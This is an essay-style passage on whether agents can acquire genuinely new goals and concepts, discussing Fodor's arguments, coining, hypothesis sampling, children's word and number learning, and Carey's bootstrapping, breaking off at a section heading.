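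Much depends on what "already" means in the conclusion. The first two premises show only that an agent can represent a goal at the moment it adopts it. That would be true even of a woman who at four could not have represented the goals she has at forty. Only the third premise, which is Fodor's, counts against this kind of growth, and only against growth by learning. Fodor allowed that people can acquire concepts in other ways, such as triggering. So even if all the premises are true, people may come to have goals they could not once have represented, though they would not acquire them by weighing evidence.

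### Three meanings of "new goal"

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes systems that only pursue the goals their designers gave them from agents, which also develop "new" goals, meaning goals they didn't start with. A goal could be new in this sense because the agent had never adopted it, had never combined the concepts in it, or had lacked one of those concepts.

Suppose a woman has known since childhood what a marathon is, and at forty-five she decides to run one. The goal is newly adopted, but she has thought about running a marathon many times, for instance when she wondered whether her brother would run one. In Fodor's picture, the sentence I RUN A MARATHON goes into her box for things to bring about, and her concepts stay the same.

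Davidson and colleagues mention a man called Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a grocery store's car park. Any driver has the concepts PARK, SPACE and EVERY, but very few drivers have combined them in this way. One visit cannot show whether Wild has succeeded, so his goal-achievement function has to take in his whole parking history h. It could be

R(h) = number of different spaces he has used / number of spaces in the car park,

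and he is finished when R(h) = 1. People who hear about Wild's goal understand it at once, which is good evidence that they could already express it. This is a newly combined goal.

Newly combined goals can be very varied. Davidson and colleagues could write all the bedroom games in a single small language, yet they found 126 distinct structures among them, not counting differences in the objects used. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 appeared only once. One player's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

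A goal that needs a new primitive is different. Imagine that the dax learner, whose only concepts for sorting objects are SMALL and RED, is a robot that chooses what to put in a box. A goal for it might be that the thing in the box is small, or that it is red but not small. Let f(s) be the fullest description of a state s that the robot can give using its concepts. In state a there is a small red ball in the box, and in state b there is a small red cube. The robot describes both as a small red thing in the box, so

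f(a) = f(b).

Any goal-achievement function that the robot builds from its concepts can depend on the state only through f. So for every such function R,

R(a) = R(b).

But a function for the goal of having something round in the box has to return 1 for a and 0 for b, and the robot cannot write a formula of any length that does this. It can build sixteen goal-achievement functions for the thing in the box, one for each of its rules for "dax", but none of them is about roundness. It might get further with a goal set by description, such as collecting whatever a certain person calls a dax, which the next section discusses.

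A human example that everyone would accept is harder to find, because philosophers disagree about which concepts are primitive. If CARBURETOR has no parts, as Fodor thought in 1981, then the first engineer who set out to build one needed a new primitive. If it means something like a device that mixes fuel with air, she only needed a new combination of existing concepts. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which people jump onto a pole standing in a canal and try to land as far away as possible on the other side. Someone who has just read this description can decide to try the sport and can tell if she has failed.

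Fodor could reply that this person has a description that fits the sport, not the concept FIERLJEPPEN. But a description may be enough to have a goal. Fodor was probably right that nobody can define "paint", yet someone who wants to cover a fence evenly in green knows what to do and when to stop. Her goal differs from that of someone who wants to PAINT the fence, just as a thought about Orwell differs from a thought about Eric Blair, but both people will do much the same thing and stop at the same point. So even if most single-word concepts have no parts, people may seldom need a new primitive concept to set a new goal.

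The best candidates for new goals are those that cannot be described in older terms, and these probably involve the senses. At the Cognitive Science Society symposium, Mandler said that the only concepts without structure that she knew of were sensory ones such as RED. She added that children can be as old as three before they make any progress in learning colours. A child with no concept RED cannot decide to collect the red bricks, and her spatial concepts, such as UP and CONTAINER, would not help her describe their colour.

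### What the 1975 and 2008 arguments rule out

In 1975 Fodor argued that learning cannot increase expressive power. The woman who decides to run a marathon could already represent her goal, and Wild could already represent his, in the sense that he had all its parts. Fodor's argument therefore allows both goals to be new, and rules out only learning a goal that needs a new primitive. Even theorists who accepted the argument usually left room for new combinations. Rule and Piantadosi quote the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who wrote that learning can consist only of "creating novel combinations of primitives already innately available".

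The 2008 argument seems to pose a bigger problem for the claim that Wild's goal was new, because it covers complex concepts and rests on the claim that anyone who can think about Cs has the concept C. Fodor's earlier paper *Having Concepts* describes having a concept as being able to think about Cs "as such". Wild must have thought about parking in every space before he decided to do it, so by this standard he had the concept before he adopted the goal. That is true, but it doesn't follow that he had it the day before, when the idea had not yet occurred to him.

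Whether Wild's goal was new depends on what "can think" means. If he could think about parking in every space because he had the parts and could combine them, then he had the concept from about the time he learned to drive, and so does every other driver. On this reading no combination is ever new, but only because we count every combination a person could make as one she already has. If "can think" means that he could bring the idea to mind without first putting it together, then he lacked the concept the day before and gained it by combining the parts. Fodor's argument does not rule this out, since it is about people who confirm hypotheses, and Wild did not confirm one. So the 2008 argument gives us a reason not to say that Wild *learned* his goal, but no reason to deny that he invented it.

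The argument does apply directly to people who learn a goal from someone else's behavior. Suppose a boy watches his sister throw a ball from the rug and tries to work out what she is aiming for. Perhaps she wants it to land in the bin, or to hit the wall first. He compares these guesses with what she does, just as the dax learner compares rules with labelled blocks. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their goal programs as the starting set of hypotheses for a model that infers people's goals. The boy can work out his sister's goal only if he can formulate it. If he then adopts it himself, he will already have thought of it as a guess about her.

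### Choosing from a fixed set

The programs discussed earlier choose their goals from a fixed goal space, which suggests a more formal version of the argument. Let G be a set of goals. At each step t, an agent draws a goal g_t at random from a probability distribution p_t, which may change in any way from step to step as long as it always gives G a total probability of 1. Then at every step

P(g_t is not in G) = 1 − p_t(G) = 0.

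If each of the first n goals has probability 0 of lying outside G, the probability that at least one of them does is also 0, because it is at most the sum of those n probabilities. Under many learning rules, a goal with probability 0 stays at 0, just as under Bayes' rule, because the rules multiply each goal's probability by some measure of how useful it has been and then rescale.

The argument seems to show that an agent cannot invent a goal outside G. Whether that is interesting depends on what G is. If G contains every goal the agent could generate, then inventing a goal outside G is contradictory, because generating the goal would show that it was in G. But the same is true of a person who gains a new concept through brain surgery, and of every other possible agent, so it does not tell us what any particular agent can or can't do.

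Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, similarly argues that any learner, human or computer, must have a built-in hypothesis space in the same sense that a Bayesian model has one. If she is right, having such a space doesn't distinguish learners that can come up with something new from learners that can't.

Now suppose that G contains only the goals the agent can currently generate, and call this set G_t. It is then a substantive question whether G_(t+1) can include a goal that G_t did not. The sampling result does not answer it, because that result assumes the set stays the same. The answer depends on how the agent produces its goals and whether anything that happens to the agent can change that process.

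The answer may also depend on how generously we interpret "can generate". Take an agent that has CAUSE, GO, UP, AND, ME, BALL and BLOCK, and suppose that it can handle at most eight symbols at a time. It might want to lift both the ball and the block:

AND(CAUSE(ME, GO(BALL, UP)), CAUSE(ME, GO(BLOCK, UP))).

This has eleven symbols, which is too many. If the agent first builds LIFT and stores it as a single symbol, the same goal becomes

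AND(LIFT(ME, BALL), LIFT(ME, BLOCK)),

which has seven. The agent can now set a goal that it could not set before, although its expressive power is the same. If we ignore the limit of eight symbols, the goal was in the set from the beginning. Fodor's 1975 argument is about expressive power, where such limits do not count, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what an agent will actually do.

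The work of Davidson and colleagues includes both a fixed set of elements and a growing one. They translated players' games into an existing language for planning problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Some games had elements with no clear equivalent in it, so the researchers kept adding to the language as they translated. They left out two games as too complex to model, one of which referred to the controls of the experiment itself. They also say that it isn't obvious how to write a goal such as doing well in school as a program. Their goal-generating program produced new games by randomly changing and recombining parts of old ones. It could produce infinitely many games but could not add new kinds of elements to its language, as the researchers had. This shows that the players' set extended beyond what the original language could express, but people may still have a fixed set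 of their own.

A fixed set of goals can still be inexhaustible. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) calls a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that an observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because there is always at least one more to come, so an agent with a finite set of goals cannot be open-ended. But an agent that tries to count to 10, then to 11, then to 12 meets the definition if the observer accepts each number as a new goal, even though all its goals have the form "count to N". Sigaud and colleagues regard this as a trivial case, and they also describe a robot that aims for higher and higher speeds without ever reaching its maximum.

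To exclude cases like these, they distinguish first-order problems, in which all the goals come from one goal space, from second-order problems, in which one open-ended process generates goal spaces and another generates goals within them. Second-order problems sound much more like invention, but the agent still draws its goal spaces from a larger set, Ω, and the sampling result applies to Ω as it did to G. If Ω contains all possible goal spaces, as in their definition, the result is trivial. If it contains only the spaces that the agent's programming can produce, the agent has a real limit, though a much wider one.

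### A goal does not have to be true

A goal, unlike a hypothesis, is not a claim about the world. A learner who thinks that daxes are red is wrong if the next dax is blue, but a girl who wants to score ten points and scores six is not wrong, though she may have been too ambitious. A goal can be worth having even if it is silly or impossible. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that such goals give people a structure for thinking and planning, and that by judging ideas against them people can discover things beyond what they knew or had observed.

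Fodor's conclusion is about learners who confirm hypotheses, so we might expect it not to apply to goals. Rule and Piantadosi report a related reply by Samet and colleagues, that people learn many things without testing hypotheses, such as an aversion to a food or how to shoot a free throw. But someone who comes to dislike oysters could already represent oysters, just as the woman who takes up marathons could already represent marathons. Neither case shows how anyone could come to want something they had never thought of.

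Removing the evidence also leaves Fodor's main difficulty in place, because the difficulty arises when the learner formulates the hypothesis, and she has to formulate a goal too. So the question becomes how an agent comes up with candidates, and here it helps that a goal does not have to be true. The dax learner has to come up with one particular rule, because only one is correct. The girl in the bedroom can come up with anything she would enjoy doing. (Why she would enjoy it is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

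Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, call it an open question how people generate new candidates from infinitely many possibilities. Their answer is that people make small random changes to their current model of the world, recombine parts of it, and select among the results. They are writing about beliefs, but the idea applies easily to goals. Suppose the girl starts with throwing a ball from the rug into the bin. If she swaps the ball for a block and the bin for the desk, she has most of the game about throwing a block onto the desk. She can produce that game by changing parts she already has, without having to think of the game first.

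This process is not circular, because the girl ends up with a thought she had not had before and the explanation does not assume that she had already had it. A learner who produces complex hypotheses this way also avoids the circularity, so goals are not special in this respect. But random changes can only rearrange the available parts. The robot with SMALL and RED could recombine its concepts forever without arriving at ROUND. The circularity therefore disappears for newly combined goals, but an agent still has no way to propose the right candidate when a goal needs a new primitive.

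The robot is also worse off than the dax learner in one way, because it gets no sign that a concept is missing when it sets its own goals. If "dax" means anything round, the learner without ROUND keeps making mistakes, which are at least a sign that something is missing. The robot could pursue every goal it can represent, do well at most of them, and never find out that collecting round objects was a possible goal.

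Rewards might provide the missing sign. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) treats goals as high-level summaries of an agent's rewards and values. It shows mathematically that any reward function can be explained in terms of goals together with the agent's detection of the effects of its own actions. It also describes a learner that was rewarded only for what was visually striking, regardless of any particular task. The learner developed representations of itself and of goals, and began to reach for things. If our robot found round objects rewarding, it would have evidence that its sixteen goals left something out. But it would then be trying to work out what the reward depends on, so its goal would again be a kind of hypothesis, which can be right or wrong. If it can consider only hypotheses made from SMALL and RED, it will not find the right one. It needs some way of gaining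 a representation of roundness that does not begin with a hypothesis about roundness.

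## Can naming, perceiving or guessing give a learner a new concept?

A robot that sorts things only by SMALL and RED cannot get ROUND by testing hypotheses, because every hypothesis it can form is about size or colour. People do seem to get new concepts, so Fodor's critics reject one of his premises. Some deny that all learning is hypothesis testing. Others accept that it is, but deny that a learner must already have every concept in the hypotheses she tests.

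### Learning without hypotheses

Someone who memorises a phone number by repeating it does not guess the number and then look for evidence that the guess was right. An animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid it from then on, without weighing other explanations of its illness. The psychologist Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, uses both cases against Fodor's claim. Margolis and Laurence add the examples of learning to play the violin, learning what an avocado tastes like, learning what is in a room by looking, and picking up an unspoken custom.

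Fodor asked why such cases count as learning when getting a concept from a blow to the head does not. Margolis and Laurence describe typical cases of learning rather than define it, and they point out that Fodor can't fairly demand a definition, since he thought hardly any word has one. In a typical case, the learner changes because of something in her surroundings, the part of her mind that changes has the function of responding in that way, and what she acquires is related in content to what she experienced. For example, repeating a phone number leaves a person with a memory of that number, which is what memory is for. A blow to the head that happened to produce the concept COW would fail the last condition, because the blow has nothing to do with cows.

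Carey's account is similar. On her view, learning changes a creature's representations in response to inputs that a scientist could recognise as relevant evidence, even if the creature never evaluates them as evidence. She notes that psychologists and students of animal behaviour have described hundreds of specialised mechanisms that work this way. One belongs to the indigo bunting, a North American songbird that migrates at night. Before its first migration, a young bunting watches the night sky and learns which point the stars appear to turn around. That point lies due north. The bird remembers the star patterns near it and can then find north at a glance. The ornithologist Stephen Emlen raised young buntings under a planetarium sky that turned around Betelgeuse, a star in Orion. In autumn they tried to fly away from Betelgeuse, as though it marked north.

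The bunting has a mechanism that computes the right star from what it sees, and it does not seem to compare hypotheses about which star that is. This is learning by either of the accounts above, though Fodor could compare it to parameter setting and deny this. The star that Emlen's birds used depended on the sky they had seen, and this kind of change is useful to buntings because it normally reflects the real sky.

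It is less clear that the bunting gains a concept. It gains a way of telling where north is, but it may always have had some inner representation of the direction to fly. Carey herself says that most of the representations that specialised mechanisms produce are not concepts. So the bunting is good evidence against Fodor's claim about learning in general, but a weak example of learning a new concept.

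Margolis and Laurence give human examples. A woman who has only ever seen white swans sees a black one, and her visual system combines BLACK and SWAN without her forming any hypothesis about the new concept. A logic student hears that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and acquires the concept VALID ARGUMENT. They also imagine a mechanism that counts which properties occur together. If most things that are F are also G, and few things have just one of the two properties, the mechanism builds the concept F AND G.

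Fodor could say either that these people are not learning or that they are secretly testing hypotheses. Margolis and Laurence find both answers implausible. The student's new concept matches her teacher's words because the function of her language faculty is to understand words, and we need not suppose that she also tests a hypothesis. This seems a good reply to Fodor's 2008 claim that nobody learns even complex concepts. But the swan-watcher already had BLACK and SWAN, so her expressive power has not grown, and Fodor's 1975 conclusion still stands. To refute it, his critics need an example of someone learning a primitive concept.

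### Shape and hidden essences

Laurence and Margolis based their example on Fodor's own theory of content. In that theory, the concept ZEBRA is about zebras because zebras reliably cause people to use it. But a horse on a dark night may also cause someone to use ZEBRA, and ZEBRA is not about horses. Fodor's solution was that horses have this effect only because zebras do. If zebras did not make people think ZEBRA, horses that look like zebras would not either, whereas zebras would still make people think ZEBRA even if horses never did. He called this asymmetric dependence.

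The theory does not specify what has to happen inside a person's head for zebras to have this effect on her. Laurence and Margolis call whatever produces the effect a sustaining mechanism. They then turn the question of how someone learns a primitive concept into the question of how she gets a sustaining mechanism for it.

They find the materials in experiments on how children learn words. In one experiment, two-and-a-half-year-olds heard a made-up name for a T-shaped piece of brass pipe. When the experimenter asked for another, they usually chose a T-shaped piece of a different material over fragments of the original. In work by Barbara Landau and her colleagues, three-year-olds applied a new noun to 95% of objects with the same shape as the original, but to only 60% of objects with a different shape. Children also treat some things as having an inner nature that matters more than how they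 look. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine taking out a dog's blood and bones and leaving the fur, or taking off the fur and leaving the rest. The children were more likely to say the dog was no longer a dog when it had lost its insides. They thought neither change mattered much for a jar.

Suppose a girl with these habits sees a zebra for the first time. It moves by itself, so she takes it to be some kind of animal. She opens a new mental symbol and attaches information to it, first the animal's shape, then its stripes and the way it runs. She also assumes that animals of this kind share some hidden property that makes them what they are. She may later apply the symbol to a horse painted with stripes, but she will take this back when she finds out about the paint. Because she is ready to take it back, the link between painted horses and the symbol depends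 on the link between zebras and the symbol. According to Fodor's theory, the symbol is now about zebras.

The symbol has no parts, because the stripes are part of what the girl believes about zebras and not part of what the symbol means. She could find out that some zebras have no stripes and still have the same concept. She also did not need to confirm any hypothesis about what ZEBRA applies to. If Laurence and Margolis are right, she has learned a primitive concept and can now think thoughts that she could not have formed by combining her earlier concepts.

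Fodor gave the reply described earlier, that someone can learn one thing and merely acquire a concept as a result. But his examples of this were flukes, whereas the girl's mind is doing what it normally does with what she sees.

Fodor also asked how a learner acquires one concept rather than another when both apply to exactly the same things. He thought the difference must be in which hypothesis she confirms. But elsewhere he explained such differences by the symbols themselves, much as two names can stand for George Orwell, and he could do the same here.

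A better objection is that the girl, pointing at a zebra, could already think of ANIMALS OF THE SAME HIDDEN KIND AS THAT ONE. That description covers all zebras and nothing else, so perhaps ZEBRA only abbreviates it. This could well be right if a concept's meaning depends on what its owner believes. It is wrong on Fodor's theory of content, because there the meaning of ZEBRA depends on what causes the girl to use it, and her beliefs matter only because they help establish that causal link. Laurence and Margolis admit that nobody knows which theory of content is correct, and they use Fodor's only as an illustration. Their argument is therefore much stronger against Fodor than against someone with a different theory of content.

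The girl could already see shapes and tell animals from other things, and she expected kinds to have hidden natures. A robot that registers only size and colour could create a new symbol on seeing a ball, but it would also apply that symbol to cubes.

### Naming whatever fits a description

Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, relies on the fact that people can describe a thing before they have a concept of it. In his example, a child who sees her father shave every morning judges that there is a kind of thing Daddy uses on his face, and then gives that kind a mental name, RAZOR. Weiskopf calls this coining. Her description represents razors indirectly, through something that happens to be true of them, while RAZOR represents them directly. Detectives do something similar in public language when they call an unknown murderer "Jack the Ripper".

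A direct concept is useful because descriptions go out of date. If Mary's favourite drink is vodka, a man can think about vodka as MARY'S FAVOURITE DRINK. But if Mary stops drinking or comes to prefer gin, he will need another way to think about vodka. Weiskopf argues that people coin concepts only for kinds that they expect to meet again or to want to know more about.

Weiskopf thinks words often prompt children to coin concepts. In a 2002 experiment by Fei Xu, nine-month-olds watched a toy duck and a ball come out one at a time from behind a screen. When the screen dropped and only one object was there, the infants were surprised if they had heard a different word for each, but not if they had heard the same word for both. Two different tones did not have this effect. Sandra Waxman and her colleagues found that preschool children who had trouble grouping pictures of different animals did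 better if the experimenter gave the group a new name. Weiskopf suggests that such a child thinks the adult must have noticed something the animals have in common, and coins a symbol for whatever it is.

These experiments show that words help children sort things, but not that the children coined a new concept. The name may have drawn their attention to a concept they already had, such as ANIMAL. Coining is still a plausible explanation of how a child gets a concept like RAZOR, since it is hard to believe that RAZOR is innate.

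Coining avoids the circle in Fodor's argument. The child's judgement that there is such a kind of thing can be true or false, and she can have evidence for it, but it uses only concepts she already has. Naming the kind is not a hypothesis. Weiskopf counts the whole process as learning because it is psychological, responds to her surroundings, leaves a lasting change and lets her do something new. Fodor might say that she learned only that the kind exists, and merely acquired RAZOR. But his conclusion would then amount to little more than a refusal to use the word "learned", since the child would have got RAZOR by reasoning about what she saw.

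The more serious objection is that coining repackages old content. If the child could already pick out razors with a description, RAZOR seems to add only convenience. Weiskopf replies that being a razor and being the kind of thing that Daddy uses on his face are different properties, although the same objects have both. If Daddy had always shaved with a sharpened shell, the description would have applied to shells, but razors would not have been shells. So the child's new thoughts about razors are true under different conditions from her old ones.

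A critic could still object that a child who has the concept ACTUALLY can think of THE KIND OF THING DADDY ACTUALLY USES ON HIS FACE. This description refers to razors even when she imagines him using a shell, so it applies to the same things as RAZOR in every imaginable situation. Weiskopf suspects that ACTUALLY is a sophisticated concept that a small child may lack, in which case coining does extend what she can express. If she has it, whether coining adds anything depends on whether expressive power includes everything she can pick out by a description or only the properties she can represent directly. Weiskopf prefers the second view, arguing that someone who could point at every cat in turn and think THAT ONE OR THAT ONE OR THAT ONE would not thereby have CAT. The example does show that picking out the right things is not enough for having a concept. But Fodor could accept this and say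 that the power to coin was itself innate, and that it already allowed for every concept the child will ever coin.

A learner can also combine coining with hypothesis testing. Suppose a child notices that certain fruits are alike in shape, smell and crunch. She hypothesizes that some hidden property explains why these features go together, and the evidence supports her. She then gives the property a new mental name with no parts, and stores its links with shape, smell and crunch as beliefs that might turn out to be false. If she finds a soft apple, she can give up the belief about crunch and keep the concept. A software robot with a Bayesian learning network has carried out this process, so it is at least possible for a learner to get a primitive concept by testing hypotheses.

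Fodor's 2008 argument does not rule this out. In one sense the child is thinking about the property of being an apple, since that property explains what she has noticed. But she thinks of it only as WHATEVER EXPLAINS THIS, so by Fodor's own "as such" standard she does not have APPLE yet. He can't say both that her description is too indirect to count as the concept and that she needed the concept to form her hypothesis.

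### Thinking something by luck

Other critics accept that the learner's hypothesis contains the new concept. Margolis and Laurence describe a dancer who misses a class and tries to work out an eight-part Scottish dance called Maxwell's Rant by watching the others. She corrects her idea of it each time, until she notices that she has left out one movement. She is now sure what the whole dance is, and only then puts all eight parts together in her mind. Her evidence came before the finished concept, so her learning is not circular. This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that no complex concept can come from hypothesis testing, although it doesn't cover the many learners who have to form a hypothesis first and then go on testing it.

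In a more general reply, Deigan grants Fodor's claim that anyone who is able to think about something as a C has the concept C. But Fodor's argument starts from the fact that the learner *does* think about Cs when she considers her hypothesis. To conclude that she was *able* to, he has to assume that people are able to do whatever they actually do.

In 1975, the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave counterexamples to the assumption that anyone who does something is able to do it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life without being able to hit it. Kenny could not spell "seize", although he got it right about half the time. In Deigan's example, a statistics student called Cindy has a bag of 10,000 numbered balls. She shakes the bag and, without looking, draws ball 58. If she put it back and tried to draw it again, her chance of success would be 1 in 10,000. She was able to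 draw a ball, but she was not able to draw ball 58, even though she drew it.

Luck matters here because many psychologists think that people sample a few hypotheses at random instead of going through them all. A family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by moving randomly from one hypothesis to another, favouring the better ones. Deigan describes a model by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum of how a child might learn about magnets. The child starts with some theory of what sticks to what. She changes a randomly chosen part of it and compares how probable her observations would be under the old and new theories. She adopts the new theory if it does better, and may adopt it even if it does worse, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. Then she makes another change.

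Suppose a child believes that there are magnets, which attract one another, and other things, which neither attract nor stick to anything. She then sees paper clips stick to a magnet but not to each other, which has a probability of, say, 1 in 100 under her theory. A random change produces a theory with a third class of things, which stick to magnets but not to each other. If the observations have a probability of 20 in 100 under the new theory, she adopts it and gains the concept MAGNETIC. A later change might take her back to the old theory, but she would accept it with a probability of only 1 in 20, and the model makes such backward steps rarer as the search goes on.

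On Deigan's account, the child did not yet have the ability to think about magnetic things when the idea first came to her, because the idea was an unlikely result of a random process. She gained this ability when the evidence supported the theory and her search settled on it, because MAGNETIC was then part of the theory she used and revised from day to day. She therefore got the ability, and with it the concept, by testing a hypothesis. The random step doesn't make the whole process irrational, because she would probably have dropped the idea if it had fitted her observations badly.

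Ullman and his colleagues were less confident. They wrote that there is a sense in which the learner must begin with all the concepts she needs, because otherwise her hypothesis space could not be defined. Deigan thinks they concede too much. He says the image of balls in a bag is misleading on this point, because the learner builds each hypothesis as she goes rather than drawing it from a set already in her mind. Similarly, a person who knows the rules of chess can produce legal games without having every legal game in her head.

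Another worry is that testing a theory seems to take skill, even if coming up with it takes only luck. Deigan answers with the example of a bad golfer whose wild shot bounces off a tree, catches the wind and stops a foot from the hole. He taps the ball in and finishes the hole one under par. He had the ability to make the last shot but not to finish one under par. Similarly, a learner may be able to test an idea once she has it, even if she lacked the ability to come up with it.

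Fodor could answer that having a concept requires only a weaker ability. Most people would understand MAGNETIC if someone explained it to them, which suggests that they could in some sense think it all along. Deigan would presumably say that the explanation does for them what the tree and the wind did for the golfer. He argues that in ordinary English "was able to" either means "managed to", in which case nobody would have the concept BEAR except while thinking about bears, or it means something that luck does not provide. He admits that someone might define a technical sense that would rescue Fodor. One candidate is that a person has a concept if she has its parts and can combine them. But Fodor's 1975 argument used that sense, and by 2008 he had decided that the resulting conclusion was too weak.

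Deigan's reply therefore works well against the 2008 argument and less well against the 1975 one. If MAGNETIC were a combination of old concepts, the child's expressive power would have stayed the same, however lucky she was to hit on it. In the magnet model, though, one of the permitted random changes is to add a new predicate that has no meaning at first. It gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears and from the child's decisions about which objects it applies to. In effect, it stands for whatever makes things stick to magnets but not to each other. So this learner too gets a new concept with the help of a description, and luck explains only how she came to try the predicate.

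### Goals set by description and goals found by chance

Weiskopf imagines a child with a new toy who thinks about THE KIND OF THING THAT MAKES THE MACHINE LIGHT UP. She might also decide to find one. Similarly, a boy who has never come across a smoke alarm might hear a chirp from the ceiling and decide to find whatever makes that noise. He has a goal, because he can tell when he has succeeded. Its goal-achievement function could be

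R(s) = 1 if the thing he has found in state s makes that noise, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has no concept of a smoke alarm can hear one and try to find the thing making the noise. They need the concepts FIND, THING, MAKE and NOISE, and some way of remembering the sound, but not the concept SMOKE ALARM. People can therefore pursue things they have no concept of. This makes the premise that an agent must have the concepts in its goal much less restrictive than it looks. The goal is still a new combination of old concepts, so Fodor could accept it without changing his view.

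When the boy finds the alarm, he can coin a concept for it and set himself the goal of finding another. This goal differs from his first one, since a phone playing a recording of the chirp would satisfy only the first and a silent alarm would satisfy only the second. If coining is learning, then the boy has acquired, through learning, a goal whose content he could not represent directly that morning. That contradicts the conclusion of the argument about goals, unless Fodor counts anything a person could describe as something she could already represent.

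The robot with only SMALL and RED can make some progress in this way too, although it cannot tell a small red ball in the box (state a) from a small red cube (state b). Suppose that a woman looks into the box and says whether the thing there is a dax, by which she means anything round, and that the robot can hear her. Its description of each state now includes her verdict v, and

v(a) = 1 but v(b) = 0.

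The robot can therefore set itself the goal of having something in the box that she calls a dax, with R(s) = v(s), and succeed by trying one object after another. Laurence and Margolis mention relying on experts as another possible sustaining mechanism, so on a causal theory of content the robot might even have a concept of roundness. But it depends on her completely. If she leaves, and half of the small red objects in the room are balls, it will do no better than chance at picking out the balls among them.

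A program that generates goals at random is the closest equivalent to Cindy's bag. Suppose it can choose among 20 things to throw, 25 places to stand and 20 targets, which makes 10,000 possible games, and it generates the game of standing by the wardrobe and throwing a slipper at the lampshade. By Deigan's reasoning, the program represented that goal without already having the ability to, and it gains the ability if it stores the game and can return to it. This gives us a reason to call the goal new even though it was one of the 10,000 from the start. In the magnet example, the child kept her new idea because it fitted the evidence. A goal cannot be true or false, so the program needs some other reason to keep a game, such as getting better at it.

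Random generation is less useful when a goal needs a new primitive. Ullman's learner can add a meaningless predicate to a theory because her observations then limit what it could stand for. Suppose the program adds a meaningless predicate F to its goals and sets out to put something F in the box. No observation would be evidence that it had succeeded or failed, so it does not yet have a goal. It would first have to connect F to something it can detect, for example by noticing that some things in the box roll when the box tips and using F for whatever makes them roll.

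## Does Carey's bootstrapping produce new concepts?

A program that adds a meaningless symbol to its goals cannot use it until the symbol acquires a meaning. Two-year-olds are in a similar position with number words. Many can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but when asked for five toys they hand over a random handful. About eighteen months later they count out exactly five. Susan Carey thinks these children have gained concepts they could not have built from the ones they already had, and her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts* uses the case against Fodor.

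Carey defends three theses in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*. The first is that babies start with innate concepts of objects, causes, agents and agents' goals, as well as a rough sense of number, and not only with sensations. The second is that conceptual development includes real breaks, after which a child can think thoughts that her earlier system could not express. The third is that some of these breaks are produced by a learning process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, Carey (2004) admits that nobody can pull herself up by her own bootstraps. She keeps the metaphor partly because she wants to explain kinds of learning that many people have argued are impossible.

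Carey agrees with Fodor that most single-word concepts are primitive and that a learner who can only combine existing primitives never gains expressive power, but she denies that learners can only combine. On her view, some new primitives are easy to learn. A child who sees her first kangaroo already has a role for the new concept, as a kind of animal, just as she did for ZEBRA. Number is harder because the child has no such role ready and has to build one.

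### Number before counting

Babies can tell roughly how many things are in front of them, and so can rats, pigeons and monkeys. This approximate number system gets less precise as collections get larger, in proportion to their size. Suppose its estimates of n things have a standard deviation of w × n and follow a bell curve. The probability of judging correctly that m things are more than n things is then

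Φ((m − n) / (w√(m² + n²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling both m and n leaves the result unchanged, so only their ratio matters. With w = 0.2, which is an illustrative value, a child would be right about 99% of the time when comparing ten things with five, and also when comparing two with one. She would be right only about 63% of the time when comparing eleven with ten. Carey concludes that this system has no representation of exactly one, and so none of adding exactly one.

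Babies also keep track of individual objects. An infant who watches crackers go into two buckets keeps a mental stand-in for each cracker and crawls to the bucket with more. Infants can do this with up to three objects. The system is exact, but it has no symbols for numbers. It represents three crackers as CRACKER, CRACKER, CRACKER. When another cracker goes into a bucket, the infant adds another stand-in, so she follows a rule about one more without having a symbol that means "one more". Carey calls numerical content of this kind implicit.

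Language is a third resource. Before they are two, children have learned some of what "a", "some" and plural endings mean. Some languages also have grammatical forms for sets of two or three, but none has one for seven.

None of these resources represents exactly seven, and people who have no counting words appear to have no other resources for number. Carey cites studies of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, and of deaf people who grew up without a sign language and invented their own gestures. The studies are good evidence that concepts of exact large numbers do not develop through brain maturation alone, but they do not show that these people lack the parts needed to build such concepts.

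### From reciting to counting

Researchers use the give-a-number task, as the psychologist Karen Wynn did in 1990, to find out what a child means by number words. The experimenter puts out a pile of toys and asks the child for one, then two, then three, and so on. Children go through the stages below in a fixed order, and the ages given are typical of middle-class American children.

| Stage | Rough age | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for three | Asked for six |
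|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One"-knower | soon after 2 | gives one | gives several | gives several | gives several |
| "Two"-knower | 7 to 9 months later | gives one | gives two | gives several | gives several |
| "Three"-knower | around 3 | gives one | gives two | gives three | gives several |
| Understands counting | 3½ to 4 | gives one | gives two | gives three | gives six |

Many children also pass through a stage of knowing "four". *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes Wynn's finding that children then generalise to the larger numbers rather than learning "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time. They have grasped the cardinal principle that the last word reached in a count tells you how many things there are.

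Children in the early stages lack more than practice at counting. Most of them can recite the list and touch one toy per word, but a "two"-knower who is asked for six toys doesn't use this routine to find the answer. Children in these stages also can't use number words they don't yet understand to estimate how many things they see. And if there are six toys and someone adds one, they don't know the new number. According to Carey, children who pass one of these tests pass all of them, although the tests make different demands on attention and memory.

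The psychologist Rochel Gelman disagrees, and thinks that children understand how counting represents number as soon as they learn to count. Carey replies in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* that much of Gelman's evidence comes from three-year-olds who had already grasped the cardinal principle. She also accepts newer evidence that some children who have not yet grasped it know that later words in the list stand for larger collections. So the change is less sudden than she first thought, though children still seem to work out late that each word stands for exactly one more than the word before.

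### Giving the words a meaning

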